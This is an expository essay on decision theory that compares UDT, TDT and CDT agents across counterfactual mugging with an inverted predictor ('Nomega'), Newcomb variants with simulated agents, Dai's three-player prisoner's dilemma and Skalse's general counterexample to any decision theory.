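In *All of winwonce's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong user winwonce starts from a prior on which the agent's world contains either Omega or Nomega, with equal probability. Nomega never asks for anything, and it gives $10,000 only to those who would refuse to pay Omega after tails.

| Situation | Prior probability | Would pay Omega | Would refuse Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
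| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| **Expected value** | | **$2,475** | **$5,000** |

The best policy is to refuse. When Omega asks for the money, the UDT agent knows she is not in Nomega's world, but she still counts that world in her calculation, as she does the heads world. Nomega's world matters more, so she keeps her $100. A CDT agent also keeps her $100, but she does so because she ignores both worlds that did not come about. An agent pays only if she counts the heads world and ignores Nomega's.

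The same reversal happened with the two rival drivers, when the traveller refused Ann because Bob was more likely to come. But refusing there meant dying in the desert whenever Ann came. Here, a UDT agent who meets Omega after tails saves $100 by refusing. She does worse than a payer only if Omega comes and the coin lands heads.

### How much likelier must Omega be?

Let w be the prior probability of Omega's world and 1 − w that of Nomega's. A policy of paying is worth 4,950w and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000(1 − w). Paying is better when

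4,950w > 10,000(1 − w),

which rearranges to

w > 10,000 / 14,950 ≈ 0.67.

Omega must therefore be about twice as likely as Nomega. The coin accounts for this factor of two, because Nomega always rewards a refuser, whereas Omega rewards a payer only after heads. If Nomega also tossed a coin and rewarded refusers only after heads, the threshold would fall to 5,000/9,950, or just over one half.

The agent may also think that neither being exists, which is surely the most likely possibility. This doesn't affect the choice, because such a world adds the same amount to the expected value of both policies. If Nomega's reward is N dollars, the agent pays when Omega is more than N/4,950 times as likely as Nomega.

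| Nomega's reward N | Omega must be more likely than Nomega by a factor of | Threshold for w |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $4,950 | 1 | 0.50 |
| $10,000 | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| $100,000 | 20.2 | 0.95 |
| $1,000,000 | 202 | 0.995 |

A very unlikely Nomega can therefore still determine the agent's choice if it offers enough. winwonce compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as God wishes because the reward would be so great if God exists. The traditional objection is that another god, who corresponds to Nomega here, might reward the opposite conduct.

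The idea is almost as old as the problem. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* (Caspian, according to a later reply) described a "counterfactual anti-mugging" by a being called No-mega, with the same rule and $10,000. Caspian then imagined a magic box with a number p written on it. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise, Omega comes out and tosses its coin. The agent may commit herself before opening the box.

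Another commenter solved the puzzle by listing the agent's four policies, which differ in whether she pays or refuses each being. Paying No-mega achieves nothing, so only her treatment of Omega matters. The commenter concluded that she should commit to paying Omega if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. The method is right, but the commenter entered the $10,000 as 10 and the $100 as 1, as if Omega were asking for $1,000. With the stated amounts, the condition is 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, so p must be below 99/299, or about 0.33. This is equivalent to the threshold for w, stated in terms of p.

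Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Caspian that the result depends on what No-mega predicts. He would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega, so No-mega would reward him only if it predicted what he would do *knowing about it*. Being asked by Omega after hearing of No-mega is a different choice point from being asked without having heard of it. An agent could refuse in the first case and pay in the second, and so collect from a No-mega that predicts only the informed choice. If No-mega predicts the uninformed choice, the agent can collect only if she gave No-mega some weight in her prior before anyone mentioned it.

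### Leaving Nomega out of the problem

Nesov objected that anyone free to add beings like Nomega can force any conclusion about any agent who cares about what she would have done. One could add a being who pays $50,000 to people who *would* pay Omega, or one who rewards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, or defection. None of the usual thought experiments would then have an answer, so he thinks it reasonable to exclude Nomegas from all of them.

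winwonce answered that counterfactual mugging is a special case. In Newcomb's problem or the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can ignore imaginary gods and respond to the situation in front of her. In counterfactual mugging, the only reason to pay is a commitment that she would have had to make before she knew which being she would meet. By the time she knows that Omega is real, she also knows that the coin landed tails.

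This answer concedes too much about the other problems. A UDT agent uses her prior to choose a policy for every situation, so a being who rewards two-boxers could also affect her choice in Newcomb's problem. Fewer such beings can affect a CDT agent's choice, because her present actions don't cause a reward that depends on an earlier prediction. Nesov is right that free use of Nomegas would unsettle every thought experiment, but for a UDT agent this may be a real consequence rather than a sign of a mistake in the argument.

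He also had to explain why a UDT agent should set aside what she knows about the coin but not what she knows about Omega. The forum post *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents this as a dilemma. Omega can convince the agent that it is honest and that no Nomega exists, but only once she has met it. If she updates on that meeting, she seems to have no reason not to update on the coin too. If she doesn't, all that matters is which policy was best under the prior she had before she learned anything about the world. The table shows how her answer changes with what she sets aside, again assuming that Omega and Nomega are equally likely.

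| What the agent sets aside | Paying | Refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| How the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| How the coin landed and which being came | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |

In his replies to winwonce, Nesov admits that he has no principled reason to stop at the second row, since UDT is meant to set aside all knowledge. He stops there because that gives a solvable problem. He thinks the agent should refuse Omega if she knows that a Nomega is at work, but not merely because one might be.

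That is a sensible rule for writing thought experiments, which exist to isolate one feature of a theory. A commenter on *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* agrees, and adds that if a realistic prior turned out to favour anti-muggers, the right response would be to change the thought experiment. But a rule about how to pose the problem doesn't imply that a UDT agent with a wider prior should pay. If she solved the easier problem instead, she could lose money by her own estimate.

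### Do opposite rewards cancel?

Nesov also argues that even if Nomegas are allowed, their rewards almost certainly cancel out when the agent's prior includes every possible being of this kind. For every Nomega who pays people who would refuse Omega, an equally likely counterpart pays the same amount to people who would not.

Let n be the prior probability of Nomega's world and m that of its mirror image, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would pay Omega. The agent should then pay Omega when

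4,950w + 10,000m > 10,000n,

or equivalently when n − m is less than 0.495w. The two need not balance exactly. It is enough for any excess of Nomega over its mirror image to stay below about half of Omega's own probability.

This condition is easy to meet if Omega is fairly likely, but hard if Omega is one remote possibility among many, because the cancellation must be more precise the less likely Omega is. Suppose Omega has a prior probability of one in a million, and Nomega and its mirror image each have a probability of about one in a thousand. These last two probabilities must then agree to within about one part in 2,000, or Nomega's small excess in probability will outweigh the expected gain from Omega.

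If beings come in mirrored pairs, Omega's mirror image could cancel Omega's effect on a UDT agent's choice only by giving Omega's exact speech and then rewarding people who refuse. If it openly announced the opposite rule, the agent could tell the two apart and treat them differently, just as the traveller pays an ordinary driver and refuses an inverted one. The mirror image would therefore have to lie, and the problem stipulates that Omega is honest. But the agent learns that Omega is honest only when she meets it, so the stipulation helps a UDT agent only if her prior already made honest Omegas more likely than lying ones.

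The case for exact balance is that the agent has no evidence either way, which is weak support for a claim that may need to hold to one part in 2,000. The same disagreement arose over *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a forum essay that says a UDT agent with a broad prior would end up obeying the whims of imaginary beings. A reader objected that these beings would have a systematic effect only if more of them rewarded an act than penalised it. The essay's author conceded that he had overstated the point, but still thought it improbable that everything would cancel. He expected that in many situations such possibilities would influence the agent more than her knowledge of her own world, unless someone had designed her prior to prevent it.

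### Is meeting Omega evidence against Nomega?

Meeting Omega would ordinarily be excellent evidence that Omega exists, and interstice, replying to winwonce, argues that a UDT agent can benefit from such evidence without formally updating. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 75% chance that she will see a sign telling her to press a red button for $5, and a 25% chance that the sign will name a green button instead. Her policy can assign a different act to each sign. Pressing whichever button the sign names always wins $5, while always pressing red wins $3.75 on average. So if she sees the green sign, she presses green, as an updating agent would, without changing her prior.

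The example works because what she does on seeing the green sign has no effect on the world with the red one. Nomega breaks this condition because it bases its reward on what she would do at the choice point she has reached, so her answer to Omega affects both worlds. winwonce makes this point in reply, and adds that if seeing Omega were enough to make her disregard Nomega's world, seeing tails would be enough to make her disregard heads. interstice accepts that the agent's choice affects the world where Nomega responds to Omega, and relies instead on that world's very low prior probability.

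The agent could not disregard the inverted predictor, Upsilon, even if Omega gave her a convincing proof that Upsilon does not exist before asking for $100. In another possible world, Upsilon gives her an equally convincing proof that Omega does not exist, then rewards her if she would have refused Omega in the first world. Neither being deceives her, because each proof is about the world in which she hears it. Omega's proof therefore leaves the prior probability of Upsilon's world unchanged. Omega would have to show her that Upsilon's world was much less likely than its own from the start, which is a claim about what her prior should have been rather than about anything she could observe.

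So an updateless agent can use an observation to choose among acts whose consequences occur in worlds consistent with it, but she must still consider a world that the observation rules out if her reward there depends on how she would respond to that observation.

### Does Nomega take longer to describe?

The strongest argument that Omega's world is more probable is based on simplicity. The Solomonoff prior, a standard idealisation of Occam's razor, weights each hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, halving the weight for each additional bit.

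interstice first supposes that Omega and Nomega each take 1,000 bits to describe, so that each has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But Nomega could base its rewards on the agent's behaviour in any world at all. To say that it has picked the world containing Omega takes roughly another 1,000 bits, which reduces its weight to 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. winwonce replies that Nomega needn't simulate Omega's world to know how the agent would behave there. interstice answers that the form of prediction does not matter, because any description of Nomega must still refer to Omega. Even if this costs only 100 extra bits, Nomega's world has 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight.

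At Nomega's original reward of $10,000, the agent pays if Omega is at least 2.02 times as likely as Nomega, a difference of slightly more than one bit. With a difference of 100 bits, Nomega would have to offer more than about $6 × 10³³ to make her refuse.

Short programs can describe enormous rewards. "Two to the power of 200" takes only a few symbols and is about 10⁶⁰. If the agent's utility can grow without limit, some version of Nomega offers a reward that outweighs its extra length, and the argument then holds only if a mirror image offering just as much cancels it out. If her utility has a limit that is not astronomically far above the value of $10,000, the argument holds.

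It also needs the Solomonoff prior, or something close to it. interstice acknowledges this, saying that the prior wholly determines what UDT does and that closeness to Solomonoff's is a good test of whether a prior is reasonable. The agent still refuses under the equal prior that winwonce started with. Even Solomonoff's prior is a family of priors, because program length depends on the programming language, and a sufficiently odd language could have a short word for Nomega and a long one for Omega. Most people would consider such a language a perverse choice, but an agent who started with it would be following UDT correctly when she refused.

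Some inverted predictors also avoid the penalty altogether. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to act on what she has observed. An updating agent refuses to pay Omega after tails, so the lizards reward that refusal. Their rule doesn't mention Omega, the $100, or coins, so a program can describe it without first describing Omega.

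In the comments on that essay, the author discusses Lizard World and considers in a footnote how far this helps the lizards. They may care about the agent's conduct in many worlds, so the hypothesis need not single out Earth. But if utility has an upper limit, a reward spread over many worlds leaves less for her conduct on Earth, which weakens her reason to refuse. The lizards could avoid this by rewarding only agents who refuse in every world. The simplicity argument therefore works against Nomega as winwonce describes it, but is much less secure against a being that favors updating in general.

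### Which predictors have a reason to exist?

Describing a predictor in bits leaves out its motives. In the desert, Ann's wish for her fare was a reason to expect more drivers like her than like Bob. Omega has no such motive. With a fair coin, it receives $100 from a payer half the time and gives her $10,000 the other half, so it loses $4,950 on average per payer. Nomega loses more, $10,000 per refuser, but since both lose money, incentives alone give no strong reason to think Omega more common.

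A self-interested Omega would have to offer worse terms. If it collected $100 after tails and paid out $90 after heads, it would gain an average of $5 from each customer. A customer might still want the deal if money were worth more to her after heads. For example, if heads meant a failed harvest and tails a good one, a farmer might gladly give up $100 in a good year for $90 in a bad one. Omega would then be acting as an insurer. An insurer that judged character well but had no courts to enforce its contracts would cover only farmers who would pay after a good harvest.

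Betting is similar. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* calls it a sort of counterfactual mugging, because each side agrees to pay on one result in return for being paid on the other. If nothing forces the loser to pay, she is in much the same position as the agent whom Omega asks for $100. Ordinary predictors therefore have a reason to exist wherever two parties can both gain from a deal that one must honour later.

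Inverted predictors can have ordinary motives too, since third parties gain from rewarding refusal when the payment would harm them. A town plagued by kidnappers might give extra protection to families who would refuse to pay a ransom, because ransoms encourage more kidnappings. An insurer's competitor might reward farmers who would default on the insurer. Incentives favour ordinary predictors in most honest trades, but they can favour inverted ones when the agent's money would go to someone dangerous.

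A UDT agent has a further difficulty in using any of this, because her knowledge that drivers want money comes from observing people, and she has to set such knowledge aside when she chooses a policy. If her original prior included worlds full of generous drivers who reward people for refusing drivers like Ann, those worlds stay in the calculation even after she learns that her own world is different. The incentive argument helps her only if its reasons were already in the prior. Before observing anything, she might work out that agents who give their resources away for nothing tend to run out of them, but she could hardly work out particular facts such as the price of petrol.

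### What depends on the prior

All agents who weigh uncertain outcomes depend somewhat on their priors, but two CDT or EDT agents with different priors will often come to agree as they see the same evidence, provided neither ruled out the truth at the start. Two UDT agents may never agree about what to do. For example, if one gives Omega three times the prior probability of Nomega and the other gives them equal probabilities, the first pays and the second refuses. Even if they agree entirely about the world they are in, including that Nomega is not in it, neither has a reason to change her policy.

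Whether UDT pays in counterfactual mugging therefore depends on the prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that the usual verdict applies to a realistic agent only if she has learned about the world for some time, has strong evidence that she faces this particular problem, and has nothing else in her prior that favors refusing. It argues that the last condition is doubtful. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, since evidence cannot teach her about possibilities she has excluded, but a broad prior is also more likely to contain something like Lizard World. If her prior makes Earth and Lizard World equally likely, and she is sure to meet Omega on Earth, the lizards need to offer only a little more than $4,950 to make her refuse.

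A commenter on the essay objected that ordinary Bayesians have this problem too. A Bayesian might start with a high probability that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples, and she would then avoid apples all her life. The commenter suggested that the remedy in both cases is a reasonable prior that gives such gods little weight. The author agreed that the apple case is a real problem but thought UDT had it significantly worse. The difference is clearest when evidence can rule out the being. A Bayesian who becomes certain that she lives on Earth can stop caring about the lizards, but a UDT agent who is just as certain cannot.

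The essay's opening example shows how much money an agent could lose by refusing to learn. Omega asks a UDT agent for $100 every week forever, always because of the same coin toss, which landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000 every week. By the hundredth week she has given away $10,000 for the sake of a world that did not happen, and her calculation is the same as it was on the first day. Some readers found this perfectly acceptable, and the author came to think that the example persuades only people who already share his doubts.

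His suggested standard, Eventual Learning, lets the agent be updateless for a while. At each moment she chooses policies using a prior that includes her older observations but not her most recent ones, and she eventually adds every observation to it. She may pay Omega at first, but she eventually accepts that the coin landed tails and stops paying. She also stops making sacrifices for the lizards once she accepts that she lives on Earth.

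The essay considers the obvious objection to Eventual Learning. If the prior is the agent's best description of reality, UDT departs from what is best in her own world only when the prior gives her a good reason to, and Eventual Learning makes her ignore that reason. An agent who foresaw this would want to rewrite herself so that she never updates. The essay replies that a reason found in the prior is not automatically a good one, because people are uncertain about which prior they ought to have and learn more about that over time.

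He does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He would still like an agent who meets Omega every week, with a fresh coin each time, to learn to pay, since she would end up far richer over many tosses. The essay leaves open whether any prior is broad enough for a UDT agent to learn this without also including beings like Nomega that stop her from learning it.

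## When do timeless agents earn less than causal agents?

Timeless agents earn less than causal agents when a reward depends on what a timeless agent would do but other agents can also collect it. The timeless agent has to forgo part of the available payoff to secure the reward, while a causal agent can take both. The agent knows the rules and Omega always tells the truth, so these cases don't require an unusual prior or a predictor the agent never meets, such as Nomega. The forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* presents the two best-known examples, which its author considers at least as fair as Newcomb's problem. Wei Dai had described a related case in 2009, in which a CDT program earns more than the TDT programs it plays against.

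### A box filled for someone else

One of the post's examples changes a single detail of Newcomb's problem. Omega offers the agent the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in box A. It tells her that it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem beforehand. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and otherwise left it empty. It doesn't tell her what the simulated agent did.

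| | Simulated agent took only B | Simulated agent took both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A TDT agent treats the simulation as another run of her own computation. If she takes both boxes, the simulated agent did too, and she gets $1,000. If she takes only box B, she gets $1,000,000, so she takes only box B. A CDT agent knows that Omega simulated someone else. She infers that the simulated TDT agent took only box B and that the box is therefore full, so she takes both and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent does the same, although she would take only box B in the standard problem, because her choice here gives her no evidence about what the simulated agent did.

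The gap is small only because box A holds so little. According to the post, box A could hold anything up to $1,000,000. If it held $999,000, the TDT agent would still take only box B, and the CDT agent would get $1,999,000, almost twice as much.

The TDT agent cannot get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes like everyone else. She would have to take both while the simulated agent took one, but the two run the same computation on the same input, so they choose alike. She can reach only the top left and bottom right of the table. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* explains this as a difference in information. Any other agent knows that she is not in the simulation, but when the TDT agent hears Omega's speech, she may be the simulated agent, whose choice decides what goes into the box.

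Several readers worried about an infinite regress, since Omega must have told the simulated agent about an earlier simulation, and so on. The simulated agent never collects any money, so Omega can avoid the regress by giving her the speech without filling her boxes, though it then tells her something false. The case only requires that the two agents cannot tell their situations apart.

The CDT agent's extra $1,000 also depends on which theory Omega simulated. If Omega had simulated a CDT agent, that agent would have taken both boxes, and no later agent could have earned more than $1,000.

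### Could a slightly different TDT agent take both?

Omega never checks what sort of agent has walked in, so an agent gains nothing merely by being unrecognisable as a duplicate of the simulated agent. Another commenter had suggested that "TDT-prime", which matches TDT except for some irrelevant detail that stops Omega from recognising it as a duplicate, would take both boxes and win. The result depends instead on whether her output could differ from the simulated agent's. One reader gave the example of an agent who converts all dollar amounts to yen before deciding. She should still be able to prove that she and the simulated agent will choose alike. So should an agent who follows TDT except when a walrus is nearby, since there is no walrus in the room.

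*Sneaky Strategies for TDT* (2012), a follow-up by the same author, describes a more deliberate strategy, in which the agent uses all her evidence to work out whether she is the simulated agent. If she can prove that she isn't, she takes both boxes. Otherwise, she takes only box B. The proof is easy if Omega publishes the simulated agent's full code, including her beliefs, preferences and limits on time and memory. An agent who finds any mismatch can take both boxes and earn as much as a CDT agent. Only an agent who matches the code exactly is limited to $1,000,000, though for any particular program, Omega could set up a problem that simulates that program.

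In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. TDT agents cooperate with their copies because each expects the other's output to match its own. The author worried that if TDT agents start looking for small differences between themselves, they might cooperate only with exact clones.

A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* proposed an answer to this. Suppose two TDT programs, Red and Blue, are identical except for a comment in the code that has no effect on how they run. If Omega announces that it simulated Red, Red takes only box B, while Blue takes both boxes because its comment differs from Red's. When Red and Blue meet in a prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate because they differ only in the comment.

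A sceptic objected that Blue was treating Red as the same program when that helped Blue and as a different one when it didn't. The reply was that Blue judges both times that Red would choose as Blue does *if Red faced the same problem*. In the prisoner's dilemma they do, because each is examining a program that is examining it. In the box problem they don't, because Red is examining its own code while Blue is examining another program's. The sceptic eventually agreed. The reply seems right, for the same reason that a TDT agent can pay an ordinary driver and refuse an inverted one.

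### When Omega keeps the code secret

Blue can take both boxes only because it knows which program Omega simulated. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* therefore has Omega pick the simulated agent at random from all TDT programs and tell the players only that it did so. No TDT agent can then prove that it wasn't the one simulated, so they all take only box B, and CDT agents again earn $1,000 more.

Omega can also choose which agent to simulate from a population that includes followers of other theories. Let t be the probability that it simulated an agent whose output matches the player's. Taking only box B adds t × $1,000,000 to her expected winnings and costs her the $1,000 in box A, so she should do it when t is greater than 1 in 1,000. The other agents' choices don't affect this comparison.

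In the simplest version, Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, so box B is full half the time. The TDT agent takes only box B and expects $500,000. The CDT agent takes both boxes, as usual, and expects $501,000. (The commenters who discuss this version mistakenly put one or the other of these averages at $500,500.) The CDT agent expects $1,000 more even though Omega treats the two theories identically.

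One reader answered by comparing any two theories that face this coin toss. With the figures corrected, an agent's expected winnings are as follows.

| | Agents of the other theory take only B | Agents of the other theory take both |
|---|---|---|
| Agents of her theory take only B | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Agents of her theory take both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Taking only box B is better by $499,000 in either column. The CDT agent gets $1,000 more than the TDT agent, but she would get $1,000,000 if CDT agents took only box B. The TDT agent gets only $500,000 because CDT agents take both boxes, so Omega leaves box B empty whenever it simulates one. The TDT agent does as well as she can, but the most she can get in this problem is less than the most the CDT agent can get.

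The result also depends on how many other agents the TDT agent counts as running her computation. A commenter on *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* argues that if Omega draws from a large enough range of programs, each version of TDT does best to take both boxes. Suppose there are 2,000 versions, all equally likely to be the simulated one. An agent who thinks her choice matches only her own version's puts t at 1 in 2,000. Taking only box B then gains her an expected $500 and costs her $1,000, so she takes both. If all 2,000 versions reason this way, box B is always empty and each gets $1,000, whereas each would get $1,000,000 if they all counted one another as running the same computation. The theory therefore has a serious gap, because it lacks a general method for working out what depends on a given computation.

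The author also considers a strategy he calls "TDT uber alles", in which TDT agents refuse to let any rival beat them. In the original two-box case they would take both boxes, so box B would be empty and everyone would get $1,000. Each would give up $999,000 to deny a CDT agent her $1,000 lead. They might hope that TDT would spread faster if agents using other theories never earned more. A commenter replied that this needs no special resolution. If holding back a competitor is worth more than $999,000 to a TDT agent, she should already do it under TDT. Otherwise, she should take the money and let the competitor have more.

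### Ten boxes and a tie-break

In the other example from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega offers an agent ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. The agent may take only one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and has put the money in the box the simulated agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega chose the lowest-numbered one.

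The prize is always in the box that the TDT agent is least likely to take, so her chance of winning is the smallest of her ten probabilities. These add up to 1, so the smallest cannot be more than 1/10. She reaches that maximum by choosing at random with equal probabilities. All ten boxes then tie, and the prize goes into box 1. A CDT or EDT agent can work this out, take box 1, and win every time. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 1%, and the others would still be certain of winning.

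Randomising is normally a good defence against a predictor. Nesov suggested a simpler case in which Omega simulates the agent herself and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulation didn't take. An agent who chooses predictably always loses, while one who tosses a coin that Omega can't foresee wins half the time, which is the best any agent can do. This defence fails in the ten-box case because of the tie-break. When the TDT agent is equally likely to take each box, no box is least likely, so Omega chooses where to put the money by a fixed rule that everyone knows.

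Two proposals try to stop CDT agents from exploiting the tie-break. One commenter suggested that Omega should have to estimate the probabilities by running the simulation many times. Random variation in the counts would then decide where the prize went, and a CDT agent could no longer predict it. The author answered that Omega might inspect the code and prove that the probabilities are equal, or treat any counts without a significant difference as a tie. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* proposes that TDT agents could make one box very slightly less likely than the rest, choosing it by a calculation that Omega can do and CDT agents can't. A CDT agent would then see what looked like a tie, take box 1, and usually be wrong. But both proposals only lower the CDT agent's chance of winning to 10%, without making the TDT agent win more often.

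The follow-up's "favourite number" strategy improves a TDT agent's chances. Each TDT agent derives a favourite number, 1 or 2, from her own source code, so that half the agents get each number, and always takes that box. If the simulated agent's favourite is 1, boxes 2 to 10 tie at zero and the prize is in box 2. If it is 2, the prize is in box 1. The real agent wins whenever the simulated agent has the other favourite, which is half the time. A CDT agent knows that the prize is in box 1 or box 2 but can't tell which, so she also wins half the time.

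Omega can defeat this by revealing more, or by simulating a different group of agents. The best strategies that the author and commenters found give these chances of winning:

| What Omega does | TDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates one TDT agent and keeps her code secret | 50% | 50% |
| Reveals the simulated agent's code, which matches the real TDT agent's | 10% | 100% |
| Reveals the simulated agent's code, which does not match | 100% | 100% |
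| Combines the choices of many randomly chosen TDT agents | 10% | 100% |
| Shows the simulated agent some other agent's code, then reveals hers to the real agent | about 91% | 100% |

Favourite numbers fail in the fourth row because no TDT agent would ever take boxes 3 to 10, so the prize would always be in box 3. In the last row, each agent instead has an unlucky number from 1 to 10 and takes that box least often, so the prize is always in the simulated agent's unlucky box. Nine times in ten, the real agent has a different unlucky number and can take the prize almost every time. When the two numbers match, she wins about one time in ten. Her overall chance of winning is therefore about 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

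These tricks help when Omega's procedure leaves agents some way to tell themselves apart, but small changes to the procedure remove it. In one version, Omega simulates agents sampled from its projections of the future, in proportion to their numbers, without mentioning TDT. If TDT agents will be by far the most common, their chance of winning is back to 10%, while a CDT agent today can still take box 1.

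### Dai's three-player game

In Dai's case, Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. One wants only paperclips and the other only staples, so neither cares how the other does. A designer submits a program as the third player, and Omega shows the program's source code to the two AIs. Omega then picks two of the three players at random to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, without telling either one which opponent it faces. The case involves no boxes and no forecast by Omega. Each player's payoff is as follows:

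| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the designer submits a CDT program, which always defects. A TDT player picked by Omega is equally likely to face the other TDT player or the CDT program. If she cooperates, so does the other TDT player, and she expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If she defects, everyone defects and she gets 1. So she cooperates. The CDT program can only meet a TDT player, so it defects against a cooperator and earns 6.

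If the designer submits a TDT program, all three players reason alike and cooperate, and the program earns 5. If it defected, the other two would defect too, and it would earn 1 rather than 6. The designer therefore does better by submitting the CDT program, even if she follows TDT herself.

More generally, suppose a TDT player's opponent has a chance s of choosing as she does, and all other opponents defect. Cooperating is then worth 5s and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates as long as s is above one fifth. CDT programs can exploit her even when her opponent has almost a four-in-five chance of defecting. But they keep this advantage only while there are enough TDT players. If two of the three players ran CDT, the one TDT player would have nobody to cooperate with, so she would defect and everyone would earn 1.

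Yudkowsky replied that the TDT players might decide to defect whenever the designer submitted a CDT program. The CDT program would then earn 1, and a designer who foresaw this would submit a TDT program and earn 5. If the designer submits a CDT program anyway, carrying out the threat gets the TDT players 1 instead of 2.5. If the threat leads the designer to submit a TDT program with probability d, the TDT players' expected payoff is 5d + (1 − d), which is more than 2.5 only if d is above 3/8.

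Dai answered that the game then has at least two equilibria, including one where the designer still submits a CDT program, and asked how the players would choose between them. He then changed the game so that Omega builds the two AIs after the designer has finished. Their initial beliefs include the submitted code but don't mention a designer. Yudkowsky thought that the AIs could still infer that somebody had chosen the program, and might see that choice as the real act of defection. Dai conceded that this version was less convincing.

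In his better answer, Dai questioned whether the threat to punish converts to CDT was credible. He imagined a player who takes part in person and can rewrite herself as a CDT agent before the TDT players see her code. If everyone knows that most of Omega's players ran CDT from the start, the TDT players can't tell the few converts from the rest. To punish the converts, they would have to defect against every CDT player, including the majority who never chose CDT and so couldn't have been deterred. Another participant made the same point with a child born with a mutation for CDT in a population of TDT agents. The child would do very well in prisoner's dilemmas with the neighbours, and evolution doesn't respond to threats. Dai admitted that he couldn't define credibility formally for agents of this kind.

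Yudkowsky compared the CDT program to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. If such cards are rare, TDT players may keep cooperating and the cards will do well, but this doesn't make a card more rational than the players. He was wary of relying on this argument, since a card marked "take only box B" beats a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. He thought the main problem was that TDT had no account of whose decision comes first when each player's choice depends on the other's. A player who can fix her choice first and let the others adapt has the advantage in this game.

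### What an inverted driver has in common with these cases

The Omega with ten boxes is the most like an inverted driver, because both act on the reverse of what they foresee. A traveller can satisfy an inverted driver by refusing to pay him, but the TDT agent can't satisfy the ten-box Omega in the same way, because the prize moves when she changes her disposition. The Omega with two boxes rewards the disposition to take one box, as an ordinary, non-inverted predictor does, but it gives the reward to whoever walks in.

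The desert equivalent would be a driver like Ann who reads a TDT traveller's face and, if she predicts that the traveller will pay, also picks up a CDT traveller waiting nearby. The TDT traveller pays in town and ends with $999,000, while the CDT traveller keeps her money and ends with $1,000,000. If the TDT traveller were disposed to refuse, Ann would leave them both to die. In the earlier cases, each driver predicted the behaviour of the traveller who wanted the lift, so another traveller's willingness to pay could never get a CDT traveller a lift.

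The TDT agent's losses also have different causes. When Bob was much more likely to come than Ann, the TDT traveller would have done better with a policy of refusing to pay Ann. In the two-box case, the TDT agent already earns as much as any policy could give her. Becoming updateless wouldn't help, because Omega could simulate a UDT agent instead. A UDT agent would then take only box B and also earn $1,000 less than the CDT agent.

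## Can a losing case be built against every decision theory?

A losing case can be built against every decision theory, if that means a problem in which followers of some other theory earn more. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a recipe for building such a problem for any theory. The recipe needs only a box whose contents depend on what the theory advises, not an inverted predictor or any other forecast of the agent. Losing in such a problem doesn't show that the agent overlooked a better policy, because a theory's followers can earn less than others even when it gives the best advice it could have given there.

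### A box that depends on a theory's advice

Let XDT be any decision theory. An agent may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The organiser has worked out whether XDT permits taking the opaque box in this problem. If it does, the opaque box is empty. Otherwise, the opaque box holds $2,000. The agent knows this rule. Skalse calls this problem DP(XDT).

He argues against the claim that followers of some theory do at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem. He assumes for now that DP(XDT) is fair and that XDT always permits at least one act. He then needs only a rival theory, YDT, that does better in each possible case.

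| XDT permits | Opaque box | XDT follower gets | YDT recommends | YDT follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | Transparent | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | Transparent | $1,000 |

When XDT permits only one box, YDT recommends the other, and its followers earn $1,000 more. When XDT permits both, an XDT follower who takes the transparent box earns as much as a YDT follower, but XDT also permits the empty box, so following it does not guarantee doing as well as other agents.

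Randomising doesn't help. If XDT tells its followers to take the opaque box with probability p, where p is above zero, it permits taking that box and the organiser leaves it empty. A follower expects $1,000 × (1 − p), which is $500 for a fair coin, while YDT's follower takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. XDT might instead permit a whole set of probabilities. If the set includes anything above zero, the box is empty, and the only followers who tie with YDT are those who choose p = 0. (Skalse writes that a follower who takes the opaque box for certain could find $2,000 in it, but by his own rule it would be empty. The argument survives the slip.)

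Under some theories, such as UDT, what an agent should do depends on its prior. For these, the organiser fills the box according to what the theory permits an agent with a particular prior D to do. Adding exceptions to a theory doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose XDT permits only taking the transparent box, and XDT+ is the same except in DP(XDT), where it prescribes taking the opaque box. Followers of XDT+ collect $2,000 in DP(XDT), but they come second in DP(XDT+). The same construction works however many exceptions are added, because the organiser can still ask what the resulting theory permits.

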